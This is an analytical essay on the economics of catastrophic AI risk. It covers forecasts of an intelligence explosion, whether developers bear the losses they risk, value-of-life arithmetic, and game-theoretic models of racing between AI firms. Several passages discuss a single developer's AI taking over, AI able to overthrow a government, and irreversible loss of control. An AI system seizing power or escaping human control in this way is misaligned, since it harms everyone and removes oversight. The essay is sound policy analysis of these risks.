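In November 2026 Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. His argument starts from mathematics, where AIs have solved hundreds of well-defined problems by persistence and by connecting ideas from different areas. They have shown little ability to ask deep new questions, which is a serious limitation in mathematics because mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs. He thinks this limitation matters much less in AI research, where companies mostly want recipes that improve models, whether or not anyone knows why they work.

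That is plausible, but Epoch AI tested models on almost exactly this kind of task, and they did poorly. Patel concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel hosted, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance of an explosion above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AIs could keep improving quickly with a fixed stock of chips and little new data from the world. In the scenario Erdil doubts, better AIs use the same chips more and more efficiently, and ten years of progress might take six months. The alignment researcher Paul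 Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown, as Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect much slower change. In their view of AI as a normal technology, inventing a method is only the first stage. Companies then have to build useful products from it, and people and organisations have to change how they work, which may take decades. Reorganising factories around electric motors took that long. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals or courts overnight, but a weaker reason to doubt a sudden change inside an AI company, which can use its own models as soon as they exist. By Anthropic's own measure, which Patel cites, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1%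 in February 2026 to more than 26% in August.

An intelligence explosion wouldn't necessarily lead to a sudden takeover, because several developers might go through one at about the same time. But the chance of a takeover doesn't look negligible. Erdil, the sceptic in that debate, puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at 20%. If a single developer's AI ended up stronger than the rest of the world in one explosion out of ten, the chance of a takeover before 2029 would be 2%, which is higher than Hanson's estimate of well under 1%. The one in ten is my guess, and Hanson could reasonably argue for a lower number. But to get below 1%, he would have to argue that this would happen in fewer than one explosion in 20, or that Erdil's 20% is too high.

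An explosion would also make today's small gaps matter more. If ten years of progress took six months, a rival three months behind would be five years behind at the old pace, roughly the gap between 2021 and 2026 models. The rival would speed up too if it had enough compute, but it might still be three months behind when the leader's AI became dangerous.

### A few developers with many copies

For now, the evidence points to a third arrangement, in which a few large developers stay within months of each other and each runs a huge number of copies of a few models. Goldstein and Salib note that ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users. This arrangement differs from the sudden-takeover case because no developer dominates, and from the many-systems case because there are few independent systems.

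Hanson's premise that no single system outmatches all the others holds today, but it relies on three or four companies, which have reasons to race each other. Hanson also expected that the world could tolerate the equivalent of an occasional coup, because each venture would be a small part of it. But a model that does much of the work in thousands of firms isn't a small part of the world, and its copies may all have the same flaw. The copies might also share motives, which would affect whether property rights hold.

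The premise about liability and insurance is more doubtful. Suppose 10,000 firms each face a one-in-1,000 chance per year that their AI causes $1 million of damage to strangers. If the failures are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and will rarely face more than twice that. If all the firms use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still $10 million a year, but there are no claims in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion of claims in the other one. An insurer that had set aside $20 million would go bankrupt, and most of the victims would get nothing.

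## Whether developers bear the losses they risk

Hanson's first premise, that the owner bears most of the loss when an AI system escapes control, is plausible for many ordinary failures. In *The Big Whine*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) notes that AI could cause many disasters that humanity would survive but the company responsible almost certainly wouldn't. Some of these would cost bystanders more than the company could ever pay. At first sight, the premise holds even better if AI kills everyone, because its makers would die too and so seem to have as much reason as anyone to prevent it.

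### Externality or ignorance

Matthew Barnett, who researches the economics of AI, raised one version of this objection on an online forum. He was replying to *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a guide for philanthropists that compares AI companies to chemical companies that pollute rivers, because both keep the profits while society bears the harm. Barnett argued that an existential risk also falls on developers, so it was unclear to him why rational and fully informed developers would race dangerously. He accepted that AI has negative externalities, but said that other technologies do too, and he thought AI was unusual only in the size of its effects, both good and bad.

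Barnett worries more about a "knowledge problem". Nobody can easily predict what will happen once people have used AI widely for decades, so developers may act unwisely even if they have no incentive to act irresponsibly. An externality might justify a tax on AI development, unless the benefits to outsiders outweigh the harms, but the remedy for ignorance is research into how AI will affect the world. Ignorance that everyone shares also isn't a market failure, just as the American economy of 1900 didn't fail by not producing personal computers, which nobody yet knew how to make.

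Barnett is right to separate the two problems, but people who bear part of a loss can still ignore the rest of it. Drunk drivers risk their own lives, which is some deterrent, but they still have too little reason to think about the people they might hit.

### A release with a one-in-a-thousand risk

An invented example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose releasing a new model would earn a firm $50 billion and add 0.1% to the chance of human extinction. The firm has 10,000 owners and staff, who value their lives at $10 million each. American government agencies use roughly this figure when they set safety policy, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

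Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and it isn't a price for any particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. That figure may be low for Americans. *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the economist Kip Viscusi uses labour market data to value one year of life at $600,000 to $800,000. At Viscusi's 3% interest rate, 40 more years would be worth about $14 million to $18 million.

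If the owners and staff value their lives at $10 million each, their lives are worth $100 billion to them in total, and a 0.1% risk of death costs them $100 million. The release earns $50 billion, so self-preservation would stop the firm only if the added risk reached 50%.

For the rest of the world, suppose we value each life at $1 million. This is much lower than the American figure because most people have far less money to spend on safety, not because their lives matter less. Eight billion lives are then worth $8 quadrillion, and a 0.1% risk to them costs $8 trillion. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) does the same calculation in lives in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* and finds that cutting the risk by 0.1% would save more than eight million people in expectation. The firm's owners and staff bear about one 80,000th of the loss. They know all the relevant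 numbers and still release the model, so ignorance can't explain their decision.

But the $50 billion is only part of what the release is worth, because most of the benefit of an invention goes to customers and imitators. Economists often use William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value they create. Assuming that estimate also applies to AI, the release is worth about $2.3 trillion to the world.

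A share that small is at least conceivable. Wolfers and Vanek Smith (2026), in *One Quadrillion Dollars*, suppose that AI permanently raises American productivity by 50%, or $15 trillion a year. At 5% interest, that stream of income is worth about $300 trillion today. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which is 0.5% of that amount. Four companies of that size would together be worth 2% of it, although their investors may expect a productivity gain much smaller than 50%.

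Once these benefits count, the answer depends on the size of the risk:

| Added risk of extinction | Expected loss to owners and staff | Expected loss to the world | Does the firm gain from the release? | Does the world? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | $60 billion | $4,800 trillion | No | No |
| 1% | $1 billion | $80 trillion | Yes | No |
| 0.1% | $100 million | $8 trillion | Yes | No |
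| 0.01% | $10 million | $800 billion | Yes | Yes |

The world breaks even at a risk of about 0.028%, or one in 3,500. Below that, the firm still imposes a risk on strangers without paying them, but stopping the release would do more harm than good.

Even then, the firm would spend too little on precautions. Suppose $1 billion of extra testing would halve a risk of 0.01%. The testing is worth $400 billion to the world but only $5 million to the firm's owners and staff, so the firm skips it. This is a market failure, even though the release is a good idea.

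The same is true of research into how large the risk is, which complicates Barnett's distinction. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, and a $1 billion study could find out which. The study is worth nothing to the firm, which would release the model either way. Without the study, the public could only refuse the release. The study has an even chance of showing that the model is safe to release, so it would be worth about $1.1 trillion to the public. Some of the ignorance that Barnett worries about is therefore a result of the externality.

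### Who counts as an owner

The example depends on the firm having only 10,000 owners and staff. A public company could have tens of millions of part-owners through index funds and pensions. If 50 million people owned the firm and valued their lives at $10 million each, the release would earn each of them $1,000 on average and expose each to a risk they would pay $10,000 to avoid. They would be better off if the firm held back. In principle, wide enough ownership could internalise much of the externality.

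In practice, managers are judged mostly by the share price, which includes the $1,000 but not the $10,000. A manager who cared only about the share price would still count the risk of losing the company. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 0.1% risk of losing everything is an expected loss of $1.5 billion, far less than $50 billion.

Investors who fear extinction don't push the share price down much either. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, reports that people who worry about AI risk have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as to buy Nvidia shares. They expect AI to advance very quickly and see some chance that it will kill everyone, but they can only invest on the expectation of fast progress, because nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end.

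### Why the sums mislead for large risks

The 50% threshold shouldn't be taken literally. At that point, the owners and staff would each get $5 million on average for accepting a 50% chance of death, and very few people would agree to that. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, and the figure works only for those. Someone who accepts $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 chance of death won't accept $10 million for certain death, because they wouldn't be alive to spend it. They also couldn't pay $10 million to avoid certain death unless they had that much.

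In slides from July 2025, Jones describes a gamble in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. Someone with "log utility", for whom every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, would accept a 33% risk. If each doubling adds less than the one before, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because a rich person gains more from extra years of life than from buying more. A limit of 2% is probably more realistic for the firm's owners than 50%, but it's still about 70 times the world's break-even risk.

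Jones also wonders whether entrepreneurs are unusually tolerant of risk. If they are, a founder might accept a 33% risk on behalf of people who would refuse anything above 2%. That would be an externality even if the founder shared the profits equally with everyone on Earth.

Medical progress makes the gamble much more attractive. In Jones's calculations, even quite cautious people would accept a 25% risk if AI also halved death rates, because they care little whether they die from AI or from cancer. By the same reasoning, a release that saved more than eight million lives would make up for its 0.1% risk, at least if only the present population counts, so a developer who expects such cures isn't necessarily reckless.

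Self-preservation also won't restrain people who care too little about surviving. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) warns that some utilitarians at AI companies hope for a universe full of happy AIs and might risk human extinction to get it.

### How much society should spend

Jones mainly asks how much society should spend on reducing the risk, assuming that AI is coming anyway. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual American GDP per person.

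That would justify enormous spending if money could simply remove the risk, so Jones builds a model to account for how well the money works. A typical person has income y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. After a period of about ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, one more dollar for safety adds exactly as much expected future satisfaction as it takes away from the present.

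The risk itself follows the formula δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx). Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, N is the number of people who each spend x, and α measures how effective their spending is. Jones tries a wide range of values:

| Assumption | Baseline | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
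| Part of that share removed by spending a full year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With the baseline values, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from these ranges. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, and zero in 33.1%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs in which the best level was zero fell to 12.8%. All of these figures exclude any benefit to future generations. Including one future generation as large as the present population raises the best level in the baseline case from 15.8% to 29.5%.

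Spending is zero in the runs where the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. With the baseline values, the first dollar buys about $3 worth of safety, so it is worth spending. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar buys only 30 cents' worth, and the best choice is to spend nothing. A 0.1% risk was far too high in the release example because cancelling the release removes all of the added risk for $2.3 trillion, or about 2% of a year's world output. In Jones's baseline, spending a whole year's GDP removes only a quarter of the risk.

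The weakest part of the model is its guess about how effectively spending reduces risk. In the March 2025 paper, a rough calculation finds that a 1% risk justifies spending 1.8% of GDP. The July slides reach the same 1.8% from a 0.1% risk because they assume that spending is ten times as effective. Jones ends the slides by asking what evidence exists on effectiveness and how much society spends now. Without those numbers, the model makes underinvestment plausible but can't be used to estimate its size.

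The model also has only one decision-maker, who stands in for everyone, so its result is what a society would choose if it could act as one person. In reality people decide separately, and an American who spends the first dollar alone gets back only about a millionth of a cent, because the $3 of benefit is spread over some 340 million people. Jones writes in his conclusion that the actions of AI companies have "huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly Pareto inefficient. He doesn't derive this from the model, but it follows easily once each person decides separately.

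### Why so few people pay for safety

The economist James Miller, who wrote a free-market textbook, argues in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* that AI has nearly every feature that makes an externality hard to fix. Neighbors might bargain with a noisy bakery, but cleaning a whole city's air takes a government. Reducing global pollution takes agreement between countries, and politicians have little reason to prevent harm that will come decades later. With AI, people also disagree about whether the harm exists at all.

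Miller thinks markets sometimes account for the distant future. For example, a homeowner selling a house this year has a reason to repair a roof that will fail in ten years, because buyers will pay more for a house with a sound roof. But nobody owns humanity's future in a form they could sell. Miller also thinks workers who fear AI can justify staying at AI companies, since someone else would take their jobs if they left. One reader replied that a chief executive has much more control over what a company builds and can't use the same excuse.

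Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, focuses on the people who would benefit from safety. In his May 2026 Australian Treasury lecture, *The economics of human extinction*, he calls extinction "the ultimate market failure" because most of the people with a stake in preventing it aren't born yet, so they can't vote, sue, buy insurance or pay anyone to protect them.

Whether this is a market failure in the strict sense depends on how one counts people who may never exist. Leigh contrasts the "total view", on which extinction destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed, with "person-affecting" views, on which it harms only people who are already alive. Pareto efficiency raises a similar difficulty because it depends on whether anyone is worse off, and it's hard to say that someone who never exists is worse off. But in the release example, the risk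 to the eight billion people alive today is enough to make the case against going ahead.

Leigh's other main argument is that survival is a global public good. A country that reduces the risk pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country, so each would like the others to pay. For a country with 1% of the lives at stake, removing the 0.1% risk is worth $80 billion, compared with $8 trillion for the whole world. This argument is weaker for the United States. If each American life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss to 340 million Americans is $3.4 trillion. That is more than the whole world would gain from the release, so even a purely selfish American government would have good reason to stop it.

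Governments may hesitate because so many investors have bet on AI. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) argues that Americans should become more comfortable with losing that bet. The investment is large, but in the medium term it amounts to only a year or two of economic growth, whereas Wolfers puts the possible costs and benefits of very powerful AI at quadrillions of dollars or more.

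That is a good answer to investors who fear losing money, but slower progress would also delay the benefits. The productivity gain that Wolfers and Vanek Smith consider would be worth about $1 quadrillion worldwide, so at 5% interest, a one-year delay would cost roughly $50 trillion. If everyone's lives are worth $8 quadrillion in total, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Someone who thinks the total risk is 10% could easily believe that a year of safety work would achieve this, but not someone who thinks the total risk is only 0.1%.

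### When developers are sincerely optimistic

People who know a lot about AI disagree about the risk by at least that much. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. In *i think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans is more optimistic, though he describes a conference where quite a few people saw a good chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Some experts have also changed their minds. Paul Christiano long expected gradual progress that people could make safe, but now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

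Barnett's diagnosis fits best when a developer honestly believes that a release adds much less risk than most other people think. Suppose the developer puts the added risk at 0.001%, while most others put it at 0.1%. On the developer's estimate, the release costs the world $80 billion and brings it $2.3 trillion, so even a developer who cared about every stranger equally would go ahead. Whether that decision is right depends on whether the estimate is right, and caring more about other people wouldn't have corrected a wrong estimate.

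But the market may still contribute to the mistake. The developer would release the model at either level of risk, so it has little financial reason to check which is correct. Optimists are also more likely to start AI companies. If ten developers make honest estimates of the risk that are right on average, and only those with the lowest estimates go ahead, those developers will tend to have underestimated the risk.

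Another possible market failure is that the two sides can't make a deal. People who believe in the 0.1% risk would pay the firm more than $50 billion to hold back the release, and the firm would accept. But both sides would expect to gain partly because they disagree about the facts, like two people betting against each other on a horse race. It would be odd to call it a market failure whenever such a bet doesn't happen. A better test is whether the release would look worthwhile to someone who had studied the evidence and had no money at stake.

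Experience could settle some of these disagreements. In Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu proposes to confine AI systems to safe uses. Gans objects that this would prevent the experiments through which people learn, and expects society to manage faulty AIs much as it manages faulty people. Barnett is also hopeful because he expects developers to have many attempts at controlling general AI systems before those systems become more powerful than humanity. This is reasonable for mistakes that humanity survives and can learn from. Even then, the developer gains from the experiment while other people bear much of the risk.

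Optimism also can't explain the behaviour of AI company leaders who say that the risk is high. Baker thinks that if they really believed this, they would shut their companies down, as a fertiliser maker should if its product could kill millions. He suspects that they are mainly interested in money. Alexander answers this kind of suspicion by saying that the leaders were warning about the risk before they founded their companies, and many of them before they had any job in AI. If Alexander is right, these leaders already believe that the risk is far above the level at which the world breaks even, so more research might help them reduce it but isn't needed to convince them that it's too high. They may go ahead because they expect to gain so much, or because they think a less careful rival would otherwise get there first.

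## Whether competition makes developers take too much risk

AI company leaders who keep developing AI because they fear a less careful rival could all be worse off than if they had slowed down together. Barnett found it unclear why rational and fully informed developers would race dangerously when a catastrophe would hurt them too. A game between two firms, with invented numbers, shows how such a race can happen.

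### A race between two firms

Two firms compete to build a very powerful AI. The winner earns 100 if there is no catastrophe, and each firm loses an amount L if there is one. Each firm can be careful or fast:

- If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 2%.
- If only one is fast, it has a 90% chance of winning, and the risk is 6%.
- If both are fast, the odds are even again, and the risk is 10%.

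Suppose L is 600. Two careful firms each expect to earn 49 (half of a 98% chance of 100) and to lose 12 (2% of 600), which leaves 37. The same calculation gives a firm's other results:

| | The rival is careful | The rival is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm is careful | 37 | −26.6 |
| The firm is fast | 48.6 | −15 |

Each firm does better by being fast, whatever its rival does, so economists would call speed the dominant choice. Both firms therefore choose speed and expect to lose 15 each, although each could have expected to gain 37.

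When one firm speeds up and the other stays careful, the fast firm gains 11.6 and its rival loses 63.6. Most of the rival's loss is like the old bakery's lost customers, because the chance of winning has moved from one firm to the other. The remaining 24 is the rival's share of the extra danger, which the fast firm doesn't bear. Everyone outside the two firms also faces a risk four percentage points higher, and the table doesn't include their losses.

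Speeding up raises a firm's expected prize by 35.6 and the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points, whatever its rival does. The firm therefore gains from speeding up until 4% of L, its loss in a catastrophe, exceeds 35.6. That happens when L passes 890, almost nine times the prize. Above that, each firm does better by being careful, whatever the other does, so the race stops. Sharing the danger isn't enough to stop the race, because a firm that would lose six times the prize in a catastrophe still speeds up.

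Real developers could be above or below that line, depending on what they are competing for. In the earlier release example, the owners and staff valued their lives at $100 billion in total and the release earned $50 billion, so L would be 200 on this scale. If they also counted the loss of a company worth $1.5 trillion, L would be 3,200 and they would be careful. But if losing the race would destroy the company anyway, winning is worth $1.5 trillion and L falls to about 107. Firms are therefore most likely to race when they think losing would put them out of business.

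### How the number of firms matters

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote the first formal model of such a race. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If the teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves, they all choose

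s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, μ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety, and e is "enmity", which runs from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster). If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams leads them to take every precaution.

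Later work also assumes that firms have limited resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. Doom hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

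If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom. Suppose, to simplify, that a firm's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed, and that only the winner's AI can cause doom. If one of two equal firms spends 10% more on speed, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative increase of about 5%. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10% to 10.9%, a relative increase of about 9%. A firm's safety work matters only if it wins, so the firm with nine rivals gains proportionally more from speed for the same sacrifice of safety.

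Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the market exceeds a critical size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for a firm, but firms race anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well hope to win. For instance, if AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that loses every firm 600, and otherwise earns its builder 100, a firm's expected value is −40 if it builds AGI and −120 if a rival does.

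This could explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology, ask for regulation and still invest billions in it. If a rule slowed everyone down, no firm would have to sacrifice safety to keep up.

The model gives mixed results for policy:

- Merging firms reduces the pressure to race. It also reduces the number of independent rivals that could restrain a dangerous system, which is a serious drawback if Hanson is right that competition keeps AI under control.
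- Limits on resources such as computing power always delay AGI. Above the critical market size they also make it safer when it comes. Below that size they make it more dangerous, because firms with more resources would have spent some of them on safety.
- A firm that can credibly commit to more safety leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.
- A cautious public project can encourage private firms to be more careful.

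The third result doesn't hold in the two-firm game, where a firm that promised to be careful whatever its rival did would end up with −26.6. In that game, a promise helps only if it is conditional on the rival being careful too. In the richer model, firms can slow down a little at a time, and when one does, the others feel less pressure to hurry. Whether today's three or four leading developers are above or below the critical size depends on the size of the prize and the risk of doom, which nobody knows well.

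An earlier model by one of the same researchers reaches almost the opposite result. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, every firm ends up with a product, and the least restricted product determines the risk of catastrophe. Loosening the restrictions makes a product more competitive, but a small advantage brings in less when there are many firms. The gain is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of firms, which gives 0.25 for two firms, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The extra danger hardly shrinks as the number of firms grows, so if the prize is small compared with the loss, the worst case is a market with two firms.

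The difference comes from what the firms' AIs can do after the race. If the first AGI determines the outcome, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, only the winner's precautions matter. In Polborn's model, the risk depends on every firm's precautions, and a careful firm can't lower it alone but does lose customers to less careful ones. All the firms therefore choose the same restrictions, and the most reckless firm determines how loose those can be. In practice, more competitors might not help, because one of them might be more reckless than any firm already in the market.

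### Why a larger catastrophe might not deter anyone

In the two-firm game, a large enough loss stops the race, but Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that firms sometimes race no matter how large the loss would be. Economists usually expect firms to delay an irreversible investment when the outcome is very uncertain, because they can learn more by waiting. The pressure to be first weakens that reason for delay, and in Tan's model it also keeps the risk of catastrophe from affecting firms' decisions at all.

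Two players are close to deploying AGI. It is worth V to the one that deploys first, costs I to deploy, and is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, each player loses D. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

- for the leader, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower, −(1 − π)D

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which one the player prefers. A player deploys as soon as V is more than I/π, however large D is.

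Suppose deployment costs 10 and is 90% likely to be safe, and D is 600. Competing players deploy once AGI is worth 11.1, while a player with no rival that counted only its own losses would wait until AGI was worth 77.8. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". At a value of 50, for example, the leader expects to lose 25 and the follower 60, so each would rather lead. If D doubles to 1,200, the lower limit stays at 11.1 and the upper limit rises to 144.4. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of values at which players knowingly deploy at an expected loss.

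The effect is stronger if each player thinks it is the more careful one. A player who believes its own AGI has a 92% chance of being safe and the rival's has an 88% chance gains another 24 by going first (4% of 600). That is more than the cost of deployment here, so the player would deploy even if its AGI earned it nothing. Greater fear of a catastrophe therefore makes such a player more eager to deploy first.

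Tan proposes a liability that falls only on the leader, so it doesn't cancel out. With D at 600, a liability of 600 if disaster occurred would raise the deployment point from 11.1 to 77.8. A liability of 1,200, or 2D, would raise it to 144.4, where the gain covers both players' expected losses. Since nobody could collect after an existential catastrophe, the leader would have to deposit the money in advance and would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate.

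Tan accepts that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. But a smaller deposit could work, because the formula multiplies the liability by the 10% chance of disaster. If a player were certain to lose its deposit whenever it deployed without a certificate, a deposit of 120 would deter it as well as a liability of 1,200 due only after a disaster. Even the full liability covers only the two players' losses, though, and in a race between companies, almost all the loss would fall on other people.

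The prize could also be shared. In the same example, the players would wait for the socially best moment if the follower received 46% of the value of a safe AGI.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy at the same moment and with the same risk. A player who holds back then loses the prize and makes nobody safer. That may describe the last days of a race, when both players are ready, but earlier on a developer's choices can change the risk. In the two-firm game, speeding up adds four points of risk, which is why a large L restrains the firms. In Tan's own formula, π rises with the time spent on safety research, so both players would be safer if they waited together, but they deploy because neither can count on the other to wait.

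### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

At L = 600 the two-firm game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an online post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the AI race, though often described this way, is instead a "stag hunt" if the risk of doom is high enough. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

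In the post's model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligent AI. If one side builds it, either that side wins or both are doomed. Building alone is worse than not building when the expected loss from doom exceeds the expected gain from victory. This is true at any risk of doom above 10% if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, and at any risk above 1% if it is 99 times as bad. But if the other side is going to build anyway, building too adds no danger in this model and might bring victory, so it is always the better choice.

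The two-firm game has no stag hunt because a second fast firm adds as much danger as the first. If the second adds two percentage points instead of four, making the risk 8% when both are fast, the game is a stag hunt for any L between 890 and 1,830. When L is 1,000, for example, a firm with a careful rival gets 29 by being careful and 24.6 by being fast. With a fast rival, it gets −50.6 by being careful and −34 by being fast. Each firm does better by matching its rival, so two firms that start out the same way would both stay that way.

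A stag hunt can still end in a market failure, since two firms that are stuck racing miss a gain they could both have had. But this failure is much easier to fix than a prisoner's dilemma, where each firm wants to break an agreement to slow down, so someone has to enforce it. In a stag hunt, each firm wants to keep the agreement if it is confident that the other will.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern when firms can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low. Racing is no longer stable when the risk is high, so the leader pauses to let safety research or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last. Faster safety research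 and more patient firms both make a slower pace easier to sustain.

This is encouraging, but the firms in the model care only about their own profits. Suppose those profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced and by 5% if both kept pace with safety research, and that racing carried a constant risk of disaster. The firms would do better at the slower pace only if that risk were above 5% a year. Even if they cooperated perfectly, they would accept a 4% annual risk, which is far more than the rest of the world should tolerate if the disaster could be extinction.

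When the risk is low, firms may not want to slow down even if their rivals did too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who are always safe earn 59 each, and two who are never safe earn 68 each if nothing goes wrong. Both do better by being unsafe until the total risk of losing everything passes about 13%. Players who fell behind were especially likely to make unsafe choices.

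### Whether racing makes progress too fast

A commenter in an online forum debate was more sceptical. The commenter agreed that being slightly ahead can decide whether a company goes bankrupt or makes enormous profits, and that AI would probably advance more slowly without competition, but wasn't convinced that the best pace for society is meaningfully slower than the present one. The commenter argued that developers bear a large share of the risks as well as getting a large share of the benefits. Export controls, tariffs and regulation also slow AI down, the commenter added, and the politicians who get the credit for them don't bear most of the cost.

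The claim about shares doesn't fit the earlier estimates. In the release example, the firm's owners and staff bore about 1/80,000 of the loss, while innovators typically keep only about 2% of the value they create. But the 2% figure helps the commenter in a different way, because a firm that keeps so little of the value has too little reason to hurry, and competition can correct for that. The release in the example was worth making if it added less than about 0.028% to the risk of extinction. If the real risks are that small, a race that brings AI sooner could be good.

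The commenter also suggested a test. If AI companies wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do it alone, they would lobby for rules that applied to all of them and meanwhile move as fast as they could. The commenter knew of no such lobbying. That changed in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly and warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, soon expressed support.

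This is good evidence for the racing models, but another possible explanation is that leading companies benefit from rules that hold back new competitors. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics have warned about this. However, leaders who mainly wanted to protect their profits would probably prefer rules that large firms could follow easily but small firms would find expensive. A limit on how fast companies develop the most advanced models would hurt the leaders most, at least until their rivals caught up.

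Much of the disagreement about racing comes down to a few assumptions. Changing them one at a time in the original two-firm game shows how much they matter:

| Change to the game | A firm races if its loss L is below |
| --- | --- |
| None | 890 |
| A fast firm beats a careful one 60% of the time, not 90% | 185 |
| Each fast firm adds eight points of risk, not four | 400 |
| Firms believe that every risk is a quarter of its true size | 3,890 |

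The 60% case also describes a market in which the fast firm gets 60% of the business. Ordinary competition between AI companies may be more like this than like a contest with one winner, since several developers are within months of each other and all have customers. An intelligence explosion could change that by making a lead of a few months decisive. Even a firm that doubts this will happen might race in case it does.

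The models also assume that safety slows a developer down. Amodei says Anthropic has tried to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. This can work where customers want the same precautions as everyone else. A business will pay more for an AI that doesn't leak its data or delete its files, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt strangers. Competition is therefore unlikely to provide much of that protection.

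Beliefs about risk have the largest effect in the table. A firm that underestimates every risk by a factor of four keeps racing at losses that would stop a better-informed firm. If Polborn is right that the most reckless firm determines how careful the others are, persuading most developers that AI is dangerous won't do much good unless that firm is also persuaded or made to slow down.

### Why rivals don't simply agree to slow down

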